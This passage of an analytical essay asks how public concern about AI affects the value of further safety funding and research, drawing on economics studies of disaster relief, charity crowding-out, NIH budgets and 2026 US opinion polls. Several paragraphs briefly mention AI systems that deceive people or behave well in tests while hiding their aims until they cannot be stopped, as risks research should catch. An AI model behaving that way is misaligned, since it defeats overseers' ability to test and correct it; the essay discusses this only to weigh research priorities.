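Yudkowsky thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and that this cost the country trillions of dollars. Some prominent economists agreed. But the bank's governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and nobody else could change the policy. Investors who saw the mistake couldn't profit either, because share prices already reflected it.

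The policy changed in 2013, after Shinzo Abe had campaigned on the issue and become prime minister. Under a new governor, the bank set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that the economy then grew by 2.3%, although one period of growth isn't enough to show whether the critics were right. The episode does show how an election can give an institution a motive it lacks.

AI-assisted biological weapons raise a similar problem. A company that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences pays for the checks and may lose impatient customers, while nearly all the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. Public fear of such weapons could change this if politicians expected to win votes by making screening compulsory.

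#### Outsiders can't check the information

A developer that has tested its model thoroughly will say the model is safe, but so may one that has hardly tested it. If customers and legislators can't tell the difference, the careful developer gets no reward for its extra work. Similarly, an employee who knows that their company rushed its tests for loss of control may sound to outsiders much like one with a grudge.

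Public concern increases the demand for trustworthy information but doesn't make that information easier to check. It may even increase the reward for looking safe. A test that outsiders can run themselves could be worth more after the public becomes worried, because more people would act on the result.

#### Nobody can leave a bad equilibrium alone

In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing course alone. Suppose five AI developers would all prefer that each of them spend an extra six months on testing. If only one waits, it loses customers and staff to the other four. All five may therefore release their models early, even if their directors are as frightened as the public.

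Persuading one more director that AI is dangerous would achieve little here. The companies need an agreement or a law that binds all of them, and work that doesn't produce one may not change the release dates.

Yudkowsky warns that anyone who relaxes their self-criticism slightly can invent an explanation of this kind for almost anything, and he recommends checking. Before concluding that nobody had tried brighter lights, he spent hours searching online and later bought a $6 collection of research papers.

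AI alignment shows how neglect can become stronger evidence against an idea. Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015 a great deal of effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment. If academics' careers gave them no reason to look at alignment, their lack of interest was weak evidence of whether the work was worth doing. Interest has grown since, so an alignment idea that nobody is working on is now more likely to be one that somebody has examined and rejected.

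### How efficient is charity?

GiveWell at first believed that donors mostly fund projects that make good stories, leaving many excellent but dull ones unfunded. By 2013 it thought charity was more efficient than that.

Large funders were already paying for many of the best-proven health programmes. GiveWell had also identified research on how to improve research as a promising area that no major foundation seemed to work on, but when it looked more closely it found several major funders with an interest in it. Even far-fetched disasters attracted funding, with governments and others spending tens of millions of dollars on finding asteroids. US government funding strictly for biodefence had risen from about $50m in 2000 to $1.09bn in 2010. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which closed its biosecurity programme after that rise, credited the programme with drawing attention to the problem, but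 GiveWell found this causal claim unconvincing.

GiveWell concluded that one or two eccentric major funders are enough to make an underfunded area well funded. An odd or unpopular subject may therefore have plenty of money, and the only way to know is to find out who is working on it. By the same reasoning, an AI risk's prominence is a poor guide to which of its subproblems are funded.

Some readers took GiveWell to mean that all good causes already had enough money. Luke Muehlhauser rejected that reading in *How efficient is the charitable market*, published later in 2013. When GiveWell's founders first asked charities for evidence of their impact, some replied that no donor had ever asked. Muehlhauser thought donors could still do much better than average by following GiveWell's recommendations, even though GiveWell had found it surprisingly hard to improve on the work of the Gates Foundation.

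This pattern resembles Yudkowsky's housing market. A donor who finds an excellent project without money can fund it, but nobody can short-sell a bad charity, so wasteful projects can survive for years while a few careful funders take the best opportunities. A commenter on GiveWell's article similarly suggested that the problem might be too much money for weak projects rather than too little for strong ones. If so, wasteful spending on AI caused by public concern wouldn't be evidence that good projects lack funding.

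GiveWell also pointed out that progress on one problem can help another. If malaria declines, donors who worked on it may turn to other problems. A government response to a famous AI risk could likewise free a foundation to work on an obscure one. Counting only the effect on the famous risk would then understate what the response achieved.

#### Unusual values

Unlike investors, who broadly agree about what counts as profit, donors disagree about what counts as good. The researcher Brian Tomasik argued in a comment to GiveWell that someone with highly unusual values should find the charity market less efficient. This fits Behmer's later point about funding gaps that come from a difference in values.

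Karnofsky accepted the point but warned that if an opportunity looks wonderful only because one's values differ sharply from everyone else's, that is some reason to doubt those values.

Paul Christiano identified a different gap in *The efficiency of modern philanthropy* (2013). Donors want to look wise afterwards, so they neglect projects that will probably appear to have failed. Work to prevent an unlikely disaster is a clear case, because the disaster probably wouldn't have happened anyway.

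Christiano, a computer scientist, also thought that a donor who cares unusually strongly about the distant future could find work that nobody else would support. But Christiano added that if other thoughtful funders partly value the same project, they may move their money elsewhere when a new donor steps in. A donor with ordinary values loses little from this, but one with unusual values may end up paying for the shared priority while the other funders spend the freed money on things the donor doesn't care about.

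For AI, this advice favours work that depends on unusual values over work that the frightened public also wants. People can want to survive without any special concern for future generations. But Yudkowsky, writing about researchers and winter depression, distinguishes caring about something from putting it ahead of nearly everything else. A donor who shares the public's values may still differ greatly from the public in how much they would give up for safety.

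### The case that people deal with dangers they can see

Scott Adams, the cartoonist who drew *Dilbert*, proposed that people always find a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster they can see coming. His examples were famine from population growth, nuclear war, the end of oil and the US government's debts. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* offers the explanation that forecasters tend to imagine life carrying on as before, and so underestimate what people will do under pressure. An essay on the economics site Econlib adds the statistical argument that humanity couldn't have come this far unless its fears had almost never come true.

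Adams's list is weaker than it looks. Readers discussing it online pointed out that the US deficit had been shrinking while the debt continued to grow, and that Thomas Malthus predicted famine only if population growth went unchecked. The Cold War ended with a Soviet collapse that surprised almost everyone, so it is a poor example of people seeing a disaster coming and avoiding it. The list also leaves out smoking, which killed people for decades after the danger was known. In a report on slow threats, the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, takes nearly the opposite view, that slow problems seldom move people to act even when they get attention.

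Even if the rule were true, it would not show that further work has little value. A programmer who ignored the year-2000 date faults, trusting that people always avoid such disasters, would have been relying on other programmers to repair them. The value of another person's work depends on whether somebody else would do the same job in time. We can't judge that from a record of avoided disasters without evidence about who avoided them and why.

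#### Shah's argument about AI

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) contains a more detailed argument. The interviewers asked Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety, to imagine that the field disappeared but its results and the conscientious researchers elsewhere in AI remained. Shah put the chance that humanity would still avoid being wiped out by AI acting against it at very roughly 90%.

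The main reason was that Shah expected AI to improve gradually. Systems would then fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers would find the underlying causes. Shah thought an AI capable of causing extinction would almost certainly have to deceive people, and Shah would have been surprised if no weaker system had visibly tried deception first. Shah also expected developers to take care, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

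The argument depends heavily on AI progressing without sudden jumps. Shah's rough estimate of the chance of disaster rose to 70% or more in a scenario where AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. Others in the field expect companies to patch the visible symptom of a failure and release the system again. Shah disagreed, citing the large amount of research done after people discovered that AI systems could be unfair. But that example shows only that researchers responded, since companies kept using the systems in the meantime. Shah thought the companies were right to do so because the benefits outweighed the harm.

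A 90% chance of avoiding extinction also leaves a 10% risk to reduce. With eight billion people alive, cutting that risk to 9.9% would save eight million lives on average. So if further safety research can reduce the risk, Shah's estimate gives no reason to think that the research has little value.

By 2023 Shah worked at the AI company DeepMind. The introduction to *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, placed him between the optimists and the pessimists, worried about several ways AI could go wrong but not convinced that there were strong reasons to expect a terrible outcome.

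#### The commercial motive

Companies can also make money by solving some safety problems. A business won't let an AI agent manage its accounts if the agent ignores instructions, and failures cost customers more as they hand over more work. A developer whose systems do what customers intend can charge more and sell to hospitals and banks that would otherwise refuse to buy. Some alignment research is therefore ordinary product development, and large AI companies can spend far more on it than most foundations could.

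This is the closest thing to a share trader's profit. The amount of danger it addresses depends on who suffers the harm and when.

### Which AI harms the comparison covers

If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer complains or switches to another supplier. The developer therefore has a strong reason to fix the fault, and a donor who paid for the repair would mostly save the company money. The market comparison works well here, but it would work almost as well if the public had never heard of the problem, because the pressure comes from customers.

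The buyer must also notice the harm and dislike it. A legal summary with a subtle mistake may cause trouble years later, when nobody remembers which software wrote the summary. A chatbot that flatters its users may retain more of them because they like the flattery.

The comparison fails for most harms to third parties. Someone who uses AI to make a sexual image of a classmate gets the product they wanted, and the victim isn't a customer. Making the system more reliable at following instructions would make this harm worse. The same applies to fraud and biological weapons. A developer that cares about neither the victims nor its reputation has little reason to act until courts, regulators or business partners penalize it. Public concern could lead to a law that penalizes developers, which could bring their interests closer to the victims' if it is well enforced. Until then, public concern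 alone is no reason to expect that companies have taken the easy precautions.

Shah's example of unfair AI falls partly into this group, because the people a biased hiring system rejects are not its customers. Scientists studied the problem anyway, so curiosity, conscience and reputation can sometimes motivate work when profit doesn't. These motives are probably more effective at producing research than at making a company give up a useful product.

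Buyers get no warning of some harms until it is too late. Gradual disempowerment is one example, since each new system may satisfy its customers. Shah acknowledged this possibility in 2019, but the 90% estimate didn't cover it. The usual cycle of failure and repair would also not work for a system that hid its aims until nobody could stop it, unless researchers first caught that system or a weaker one doing this.

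Adams and Shah rely on different kinds of warning. Adams's rule is about disasters that take a long time to arrive. Shah used "gradual progress" to mean progress without large jumps, and noted that it could still be fast in calendar time. Ten small steps in a year might give engineers ten chances to learn from mistakes, but a legislature might not pass a single law in that time. The argument for default safety is therefore stronger for problems that engineers can fix themselves than for those that need new rules.

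Competition can also prevent a company from taking a precaution it wants to take. Shah doubted that developers would race with no thought for safety, because extinction would kill the winner too and there is no clear point at which anyone would know they had won. This argument is reasonable if developers believe the danger is real and their own caution would reduce it. It is much less reassuring if each thinks a careless rival would build the same system a month later. The argument also doesn't apply to smaller disasters that the winner would survive.

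Loss of control belongs partly in each of these groups. Customers notice when an agent disobeys a simple instruction, so companies will probably pay for research on everyday disobedience. They have less reason to pay for ways to detect a system that behaves perfectly during tests while hiding its aims, particularly if using those methods would delay a release. A donor could reasonably expect another dollar to do little for the first kind of research and much for the second, even though the same public fear is behind both.

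## Measurements outside AI: what public attention does to money and policy

How much a donor can still add depends partly on how governments and other donors respond to public attention. Severe problems tend to attract both news coverage and money, so comparing famous problems with obscure ones can't isolate the effect of attention. Economists have therefore looked for cases where attention rose or fell for reasons unrelated to the problem.

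### When the Olympics push a disaster off the news

In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a pupil shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. US television news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, a similar storm in India had made the evening news. Two days later, the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released relief money.

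In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) tested whether these two storms were typical. They examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002, 19% of which received US relief. Their first measure of competing news was whether a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games. The dates of the Games are unrelated to how badly disaster victims need help, so if disasters during the Games get less relief, the likely reason is that they get less coverage. Their second measure was the number of minutes that evening news programmes gave to their top three items over the 40 days after a disaster.

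A disaster during the Games was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and about 6 points less likely to receive relief. It needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as a disaster at an ordinary time.

News coverage had the most effect when the decision to send relief could have gone either way. For disasters that would make the news only on a quiet day, coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because a huge earthquake gets relief with or without television coverage and a small landslide usually gets none either way.

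The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The standard error on the 68-point estimate is 25 points, so the true effect could easily be 30 points or 90. Using the Olympics alone, the economists got an estimate of 110 points, which is impossible for a probability. They also couldn't tell whether officials were responding to pressure from citizens, seeking good publicity or treating coverage as a sign of what the public cared about. They measured whether the US sent any relief, which could mean an initial $25,000, not whether the relief helped anyone.

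Even so, this is good evidence that attention can bring in resources that would not have come otherwise. It is also evidence that attention depends more on drama than on need. The networks covered about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage.

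### Private gifts after a disaster

Private donors respond to coverage too. In December 2004, a tsunami caused by an earthquake off Sumatra left about 230,000 people dead or missing. *Media Coverage and Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami* (Brown and Minty, 2006) uses daily records of online gifts from eight US charities, out of three dozen asked. It compares each day's gifts over the next 100 days with the minutes of tsunami coverage on the three main evening news programmes, allowing for the time since the disaster and a tax deadline.

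An extra minute of coverage raised a day's gifts by about 13% of the daily average, or roughly $9,600 per charity. Coverage and giving might have risen together for other reasons, such as the charities' own advertising, so Brown and Minty also estimated the effect using only the changes in coverage that they could predict from news of the war in Iraq, which competed for airtime. The estimate hardly changed. But the eight charities were volunteers and may not be typical of relief charities, and the effect varied a lot among them. Gifts to two did not detectably change, and gifts to one fell slightly.

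Daily records from a few charities also can't show whether the money was new. Donors might have given the same amount a month later, or taken it from another cause. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Media and message* cites a Charities Aid Foundation estimate that the tsunami appeal diverted about £48m from other British charities. But Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) followed gifts to many charities over time and found that major appeals raised giving to the charity that made the appeal, without a later fall to offset the increase. Other charities received some gifts earlier than they otherwise would have, and their donations then dipped. The British estimate depends on an assumption about what people would have given without the tsunami, so the evidence from Scharf and colleagues is probably better, and it suggests that a burst of attention adds to total giving.

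The new money can still be spread very unevenly. By February 2005, donors had given $550 for each person affected by the tsunami, compared with $9.40 for each person affected by conflict in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A dollar given to Congo didn't necessarily do 58 times as much good, since war can make aid harder to deliver. But Congo still needed money while disaster relief as a whole was receiving record sums, so donors couldn't judge the need there from the total.

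Brown and Wong, in *Does the Type of News Coverage Influence Donations to Disaster Relief?*, studied donations after the 2008 cyclone in Myanmar. Stories about events increased donations on the same day, while stories about institutions or individual people had no discernible effect. Donations for Myanmar also seemed to compete with donations for the earthquake that struck China the same month, so two causes that attract attention at once may take money from each other.

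### Does research money follow need?

Research budgets change more slowly than disaster relief, which responds within days. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, publishes how much it spends on each disease. Researchers can compare this spending with the disease's burden, usually measured as the years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death.

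Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, compared funding with disease burden for 46 diseases. Burden in 2019 accounted for 29% of the variation in funding that year. Funding in 2008 accounted for 88%, and after controlling for it, burden explained no statistically significant additional variation. Changes in burden and funding between 2008 and 2019 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. For example, the share of the national burden due to drug use disorders rose by 58%, while funding for research on them rose by 25%.

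Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, found an even weaker link. In 2019, none of their five measures of disease burden accounted for more than about 5% of the variation in funding across 26 conditions. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* reports 31% for 38 categories in 2017. Part of the disagreement probably arises because Ballreich and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very well-funded diseases, whereas Carter and Gevorkian used plain percentages. With either method, burden accounts for less than half of the variation in funding.

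Research worldwide follows a similar pattern. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, used a language model to match 8.6 million papers to diseases. Between 1999 and 2019, the gap between what researchers studied and what made people ill shrank by half, but almost entirely because infectious diseases declined. Each disease's share of research barely changed. The exception came with Covid-19, when respiratory infections and tuberculosis went from 3% of disease research in 2019 to between 12% and 14% over the next two years. An emergency that dominates the news can evidently shift research quickly, even though research hardly responded to ordinary changes in need over two decades.

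Research money can be well placed even when it doesn't match disease burden. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* (Wang, 2026) points out that funding in proportion to suffering ignores how tractable and expensive the research is. It also ignores severity. Back and neck pain together cause almost as much of the world's total burden as malaria and tuberculosis, because so many people have mild cases, yet few would want to fund the two pairs equally. The NIH comparisons are therefore better evidence of inertia than of waste. Ballreich and colleagues doubt that scientific promise explains the inertia, because the most promising diseases to study would have had to stay the same for 11 years. They suggest that researchers and officials who have built careers around a disease defend its budget.

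#### What patient groups change

Organised advocates can overcome some of this inertia. Best (2012) followed 53 diseases over 19 years in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* and found that patient groups affected more than the funding for their own diseases. They also promoted measures for comparing diseases, changed whom politicians saw as benefiting from research, and made patients' perceived worthiness more relevant to policy. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* links lobbying by rare-disease groups to greater support in Congress. This link can't show how much of the support came from the lobbying, since groups may lobby hardest where politicians are already sympathetic.

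Alzheimer's disease shows that a political push can raise research funding quickly. NIH funding for Alzheimer's and other dementias rose from $530m in 2008 to about $2.4bn in 2019, after adjusting for inflation, while their share of the national disease burden rose by only 4%. According to Carter and Gevorkian, much of the increase followed a deliberate government decision in 2016. The money came so suddenly that it overburdened NIH staff, and some researchers added references to Alzheimer's to grants that had almost nothing to do with the disease.

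If returns were logarithmic and depended only on annual spending, the 4.5-fold increase would have cut the value of the next dollar to less than a quarter of what it was. The real fall was probably smaller, because research results last and returns therefore depend on the total spent over many years, which grew by much less than 4.5 times. Relabelled grants also raise the official figure without adding much work on the disease. A donor who estimates the value of another dollar by dividing by the headline budget will therefore overestimate how crowded Alzheimer's research has become.

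### How much do other donors give up?

If public concern leads a government to fund a charity, private donors may give less, an effect called crowding out. In the simplest economic theory, donors care only about how much the charity can spend, so each dollar of tax money replaces a dollar of gifts. Most donors also enjoy giving or want others to see them give, so crowding out is smaller than this theory predicts. Measuring it is difficult because events such as hurricanes increase both grants and gifts to the same charities, which can make it look as if grants attract donors.

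Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, tried to remove this bias. They used tax returns from 8,062 US charities between 1985 and 2002, mostly in social services such as housing, food and employment, and relied on changes in grants that they could predict from outside factors. They then separated what donors did from what the charities did:

| Effect of a $1,000 government grant | Change in the charity's money |
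|---|---|
| The grant itself | +$1,000 |
| Gifts lost because the charity does less fundraising | −$772 |
| Extra gifts from donors responding to the grant | +$45 |
| Money saved on fundraising | +$137 |
| Left for the charity's work | +$410 |

Gifts fell by $727 in all because the charity cut back on fundraising, not because donors decided that it no longer needed them. Managers often dislike fundraising, and a grant lets them do less of it even when each dollar spent on it brings in more than $5.

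The estimate depends on which charities the economists included. They left out every charity that never reported fundraising costs, and the result changed greatly when they added back those that reported such costs in only one year. Estimates also vary widely by method. In *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), De Wit and Bekkers combined earlier research and found that an extra dollar of government support reduced gifts by an average of 64 cents in experiments, whereas gifts rose by 6 cents in data from outside the laboratory. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* likewise concludes that crowding out in real life is usually small or incomplete.

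Part of the disagreement may reflect real differences among charities. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) summarises two later projects. Among more than 13,000 Canadian charities, private giving fell by nearly the full amount of the grants, mostly because the charities did less fundraising. But in Britain, Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied over 5,000 applications for lottery grants, including cases where a charity won a grant although a rival had scored slightly better. The winners' total income rose, and charities with incomes below £1m seemed to attract more money from elsewhere. These grants paid for specific new projects, so a charity couldn't easily use them to replace its ordinary fundraising. A grant can also persuade donors that a little-known charity is good.

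#### What this means for a donor to a newly popular cause

Suppose the charities working on a problem have $10m a year, and public concern brings them another $10m in government grants. If the grants crowd out no other funding, the charities have $20m, and under logarithmic returns the value of the next dollar falls by half. Andreoni and Payne's estimate of crowding out implies a total of $14.1m and a fall of 29%. A donor who reads about the new grants should therefore expect the marginal value to fall by less than their size implies, though the evidence is too mixed to say how much less.

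The donor's own gift could have a similar effect. A large organisation that has just become famous may respond to another $100,000 by cancelling a fundraising dinner. A small one with a defined project is more likely to spend the gift on that project, and may find other donors more easily afterwards. The donor can also make the gift conditional on the charity keeping up its fundraising. If Andreoni and Payne are right, a charity that kept up its fundraising after a $1,000 grant would gain $1,045 instead of $410.

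Foundations may behave differently from the people who give to a food bank. A foundation that tries to equalise marginal returns, as Open Philanthropy did within its global health grants, is closer to the donor that the simple theory assumes. Crowding out could therefore be larger in a field that depends on two or three such foundations.

### What voters reward

Governments can also spend money on a feared danger at the wrong stage. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US election results with spending on natural disasters. As the economics blog Marginal Revolution reported in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021), they found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. Yet they estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in damage.

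This is some of the best evidence for the sceptics' view that a well-known danger can leave cheap improvements undone. Everyone knows about floods and hurricanes, and politicians have a strong motive to respond to them, but mainly in ways that voters can see. The $15 figure is less certain than the voting pattern, because estimating it requires separating the effect of preparedness from everything else that reduces damage. But even if the true figure were $3, moving money from relief to preparedness could do a great deal of good.

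Public opinion seems to influence laws as well as spending. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 changes in US public opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy changed too, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often for large opinion changes on salient issues. However, pollsters tend to ask about issues that politicians are already discussing, so the sample probably overstates how often opinion affects policy.

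Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in 2014 and found that the average citizen's views had almost no separate effect on policy once they accounted for the views of rich Americans and interest groups. But average and rich citizens agreed on most of these questions, which makes their influence hard to separate. Average citizens may also get the policies they want without having caused them.

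### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan to explain when business gets its way. Few voters follow takeover law, so politicians gain little by learning about it and tend to defer to company managers, who know the subject well. The managers lobby in private, sit on the committees that draft the rules and give journalists their account of the issue. They usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in power.

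Executive pay is also a technical part of company law, but it makes voters angry. When it reached the headlines, politicians had a reason to oppose managers, and private access mattered less. A few countries and topics are too few to establish a general rule, and issues that attract public attention also differ in other ways from those that don't. But the account fits the study Behmer discussed, in which lobbying was more effective on issues with little public attention.

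Public attention therefore changes which kind of work does most to reduce a risk. Suppose a legislature is considering safety tests for a dangerous product that hardly anyone has heard of. An expert who knows the three officials drafting the rule may be able to improve it by talking to them privately, while a public campaign would probably interest no one. If an accident then makes the product front-page news, party leaders take over the decision. Private access becomes less valuable to both the expert and the manufacturers, and a campaign that shows legislators how many voters care may achieve more than before.

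Technical drafting also becomes more valuable, as it does when a policy window opens. Without a workable draft, public pressure may produce a rule that sounds strict but has little effect.

Quiet politics can return after the law passes. Newspapers cover the vote, but few will cover the meeting two years later where officials decide what counts as an adequate test. Companies will still send lawyers. An extra technical expert on the other side could be worth more there than during the campaign, especially if most advocates have moved on to the next bill.

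### What remains when attention fades

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how quickly the public loses interest in a problem. It divides what Downs called the issue-attention cycle into five stages. First, experts know about a problem before the public does. Second, a dramatic event causes alarm and confidence that society can solve it. Third, people gradually learn how much a solution would cost. Fourth, many lose interest. Fifth, the problem enters a long period of low attention with occasional revivals.

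Downs thought only some issues go through this cycle. An issue is most likely to do so when a minority suffers from the problem, when the arrangements that cause it benefit many people or a powerful few, and when the subject stops being exciting. The essay's examples include poverty and racism. A danger that threatens most people directly should hold attention longer.

Brief public attention can have lasting effects. Agencies and programmes founded at the height of concern usually survive it, and Downs expected problems that had been through the cycle to receive more effort afterwards than problems the public had not yet noticed. B. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood tested the idea in 1985 by comparing opinion polls with the creation and reorganisation of US federal bodies. This activity tended to peak at about the same time as public interest and continued after interest declined. The number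 of agencies is weak evidence of how well they work, but the result is consistent with the inertia in NIH budgets.

A short period of concern could therefore lower the value of some contributions for decades. If it creates an agency that tests dangerous products every year, another person offering the same tests will add less, even after the concern fades. But the agency's first priorities may last just as long, so persuading it to include a neglected subproblem in its first budget could be worth far more than asking ten years later, when every existing programme has staff who want to keep it.

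### Applying these measurements to AI

Eisensee and Strömberg's method could work for individual AI incidents. A researcher could compare accidents in busy news weeks with similar ones in quiet weeks, and see which led to hearings, bills or grants. The method would work less well for concern that has built up over years, because events that crowd out other news, such as the Olympics, don't last that long. There are also far fewer serious AI accidents than natural disasters, so the estimate would be even less precise.

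AI risks differ from the other cases in ways that could push the results in either direction. A new field has fewer established budgets to defend than the NIH, so its money may follow attention more easily at first. But that money may be harder to use well, because a disaster charity already knows to buy tents and food, while perhaps nobody knows what would prevent an AI system from hiding its aims.

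Most of these studies measure money, votes or numbers of papers. Healy and Malhotra came closer to measuring results by estimating the damage that preparedness prevented. For AI, a researcher might show that an accident doubled a government's safety budget without learning whether the extra money paid for better tests or for ordinary product research labeled as safety work.

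## Surveys: what people fear about AI and what they do about it

Most Americans are worried about AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of adults said they were concerned about human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The poll followed soon after a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents, so some of the worry may fade.

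### The level of concern and its trend

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) contains the longest run of comparable answers. Each year since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults, ran from 22 to 28 June 2026.

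| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new. If such concern brings in resources, some of the effect should already be visible in budgets and laws from 2023 onwards. Concern among adults under 30 has kept rising since 2023. Many of them are still choosing careers, so their views may affect the supply of researchers more than the national average does.

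In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of adults thought that AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as the 40% in 2023. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% expected more harm than good. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer. Quinnipiac offered no middle option and asked about people's own daily lives.

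Large majorities want AI companies to go more slowly. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Between 24 and 28 September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

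Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious (53% compared with 29%) in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Concern is also growing in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of prominent warnings in September 2026.

### Which danger people put first

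When pollsters ask about AI risks one at a time, majorities worry about almost all of them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In June 2025, 60% were concerned about what AI would do to relationships and 57% about jobs. Other polls cited in the paper put concern about losing control of AI at around 60%. These figures are too close together to rank the public's priorities usefully. Similarly, about eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to protecting workers, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control.

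When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, only 33% worried more about autonomous agents than about people misusing AI. A starting estimate of how many Americans would put loss of control first should therefore be closer to 33% than to 73%, and even the 33% comes from a choice between only two dangers.

Most people surveyed expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs, and their share is growing. In Gallup's survey, 79% expected this over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In Pew's, 71% expected it over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. People who expect fewer jobs in the country may not fear for their own, and these forecasts don't show whether AI is already eliminating jobs.

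AI experts rank the dangers differently from the public. In Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 56% of the public but only 25% of the experts were highly concerned about job loss, while similar shares of the two groups (66% and 70%) were highly concerned about AI spreading inaccurate information. The experts know more about the technology, but many have built careers on it, which may make them more optimistic. If they are right, funding that follows the public's worries will put too much money into work on job loss and too little into work on misinformation.

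### Where AI ranks among all issues

People who worry about AI may still consider rent, healthcare or a war more important. Several polls before the US midterm elections of November 2026 measured how people weighed AI against other issues.

Sanders and Catalini (*Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, 2026) and EconoTimes report answers to different questions from the same AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, taken between 8 and 12 October. Pew Research Center asked voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss (*Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms*, 2026). Punchbowl News surveyed senior congressional staff in the spring about what they thought mattered to voters (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026).

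| Question | AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|
| Which issues are among the most important to your vote? (AP-NORC, October) | 35% | 85% (economy) |
| What should be a high priority for the next Congress? (AP-NORC, October) | About 40% (new AI laws) | About 80% (cost of living) |
| Which one issue should candidates talk about? (Pew, July) | Under 4% | 29% (economy) |
| Which three issues will matter most to voters? (Congressional staff, spring) | 6% (AI and data centres) | 93% (inflation and cost of living) |

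Far more people name AI when a survey lets them choose many issues. More than a third of adults include it in a long list, but very few mention it first when unprompted. The unprompted answers are probably closer to what decides a vote.

The congressional staff's answers matter because politicians act on what they believe voters want. In the spring, almost none of these advisers thought AI would be a leading issue, though they may have changed their minds after the September warnings.

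Voters also haven't settled on which party to trust on AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), registered voters preferred the Democrats on AI by 42% to 29%. But *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that the Republicans had a small lead in a New York Times/Siena poll from the same month. AP-NORC found the parties almost level, with 39% trusting neither. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party's policies on AI.

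In the Quinnipiac poll, 16% of voters gave no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with 4% to 6% for each of the other six issues, including healthcare, immigration and corruption. This is another sign that many people have not thought much about the politics of AI.

In the same poll, 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. This doesn't measure how many votes the issue would win, because most of the 71% might never vote against their usual party over AI. But if even two in every hundred voters switched from one candidate to a rival because of AI, and none switched the other way, the margin between the two would change by four points. That would be enough to decide a close race, but not to change the result in a safe seat. To estimate the political pressure from public concern, a researcher would need to know how many people would switch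 and where they live.

### Why warnings of extinction have not produced a movement

Trippenbach and colleagues try to explain why years of prominent warnings about human extinction have not led to mass campaigning. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to interest the public in AI risks.

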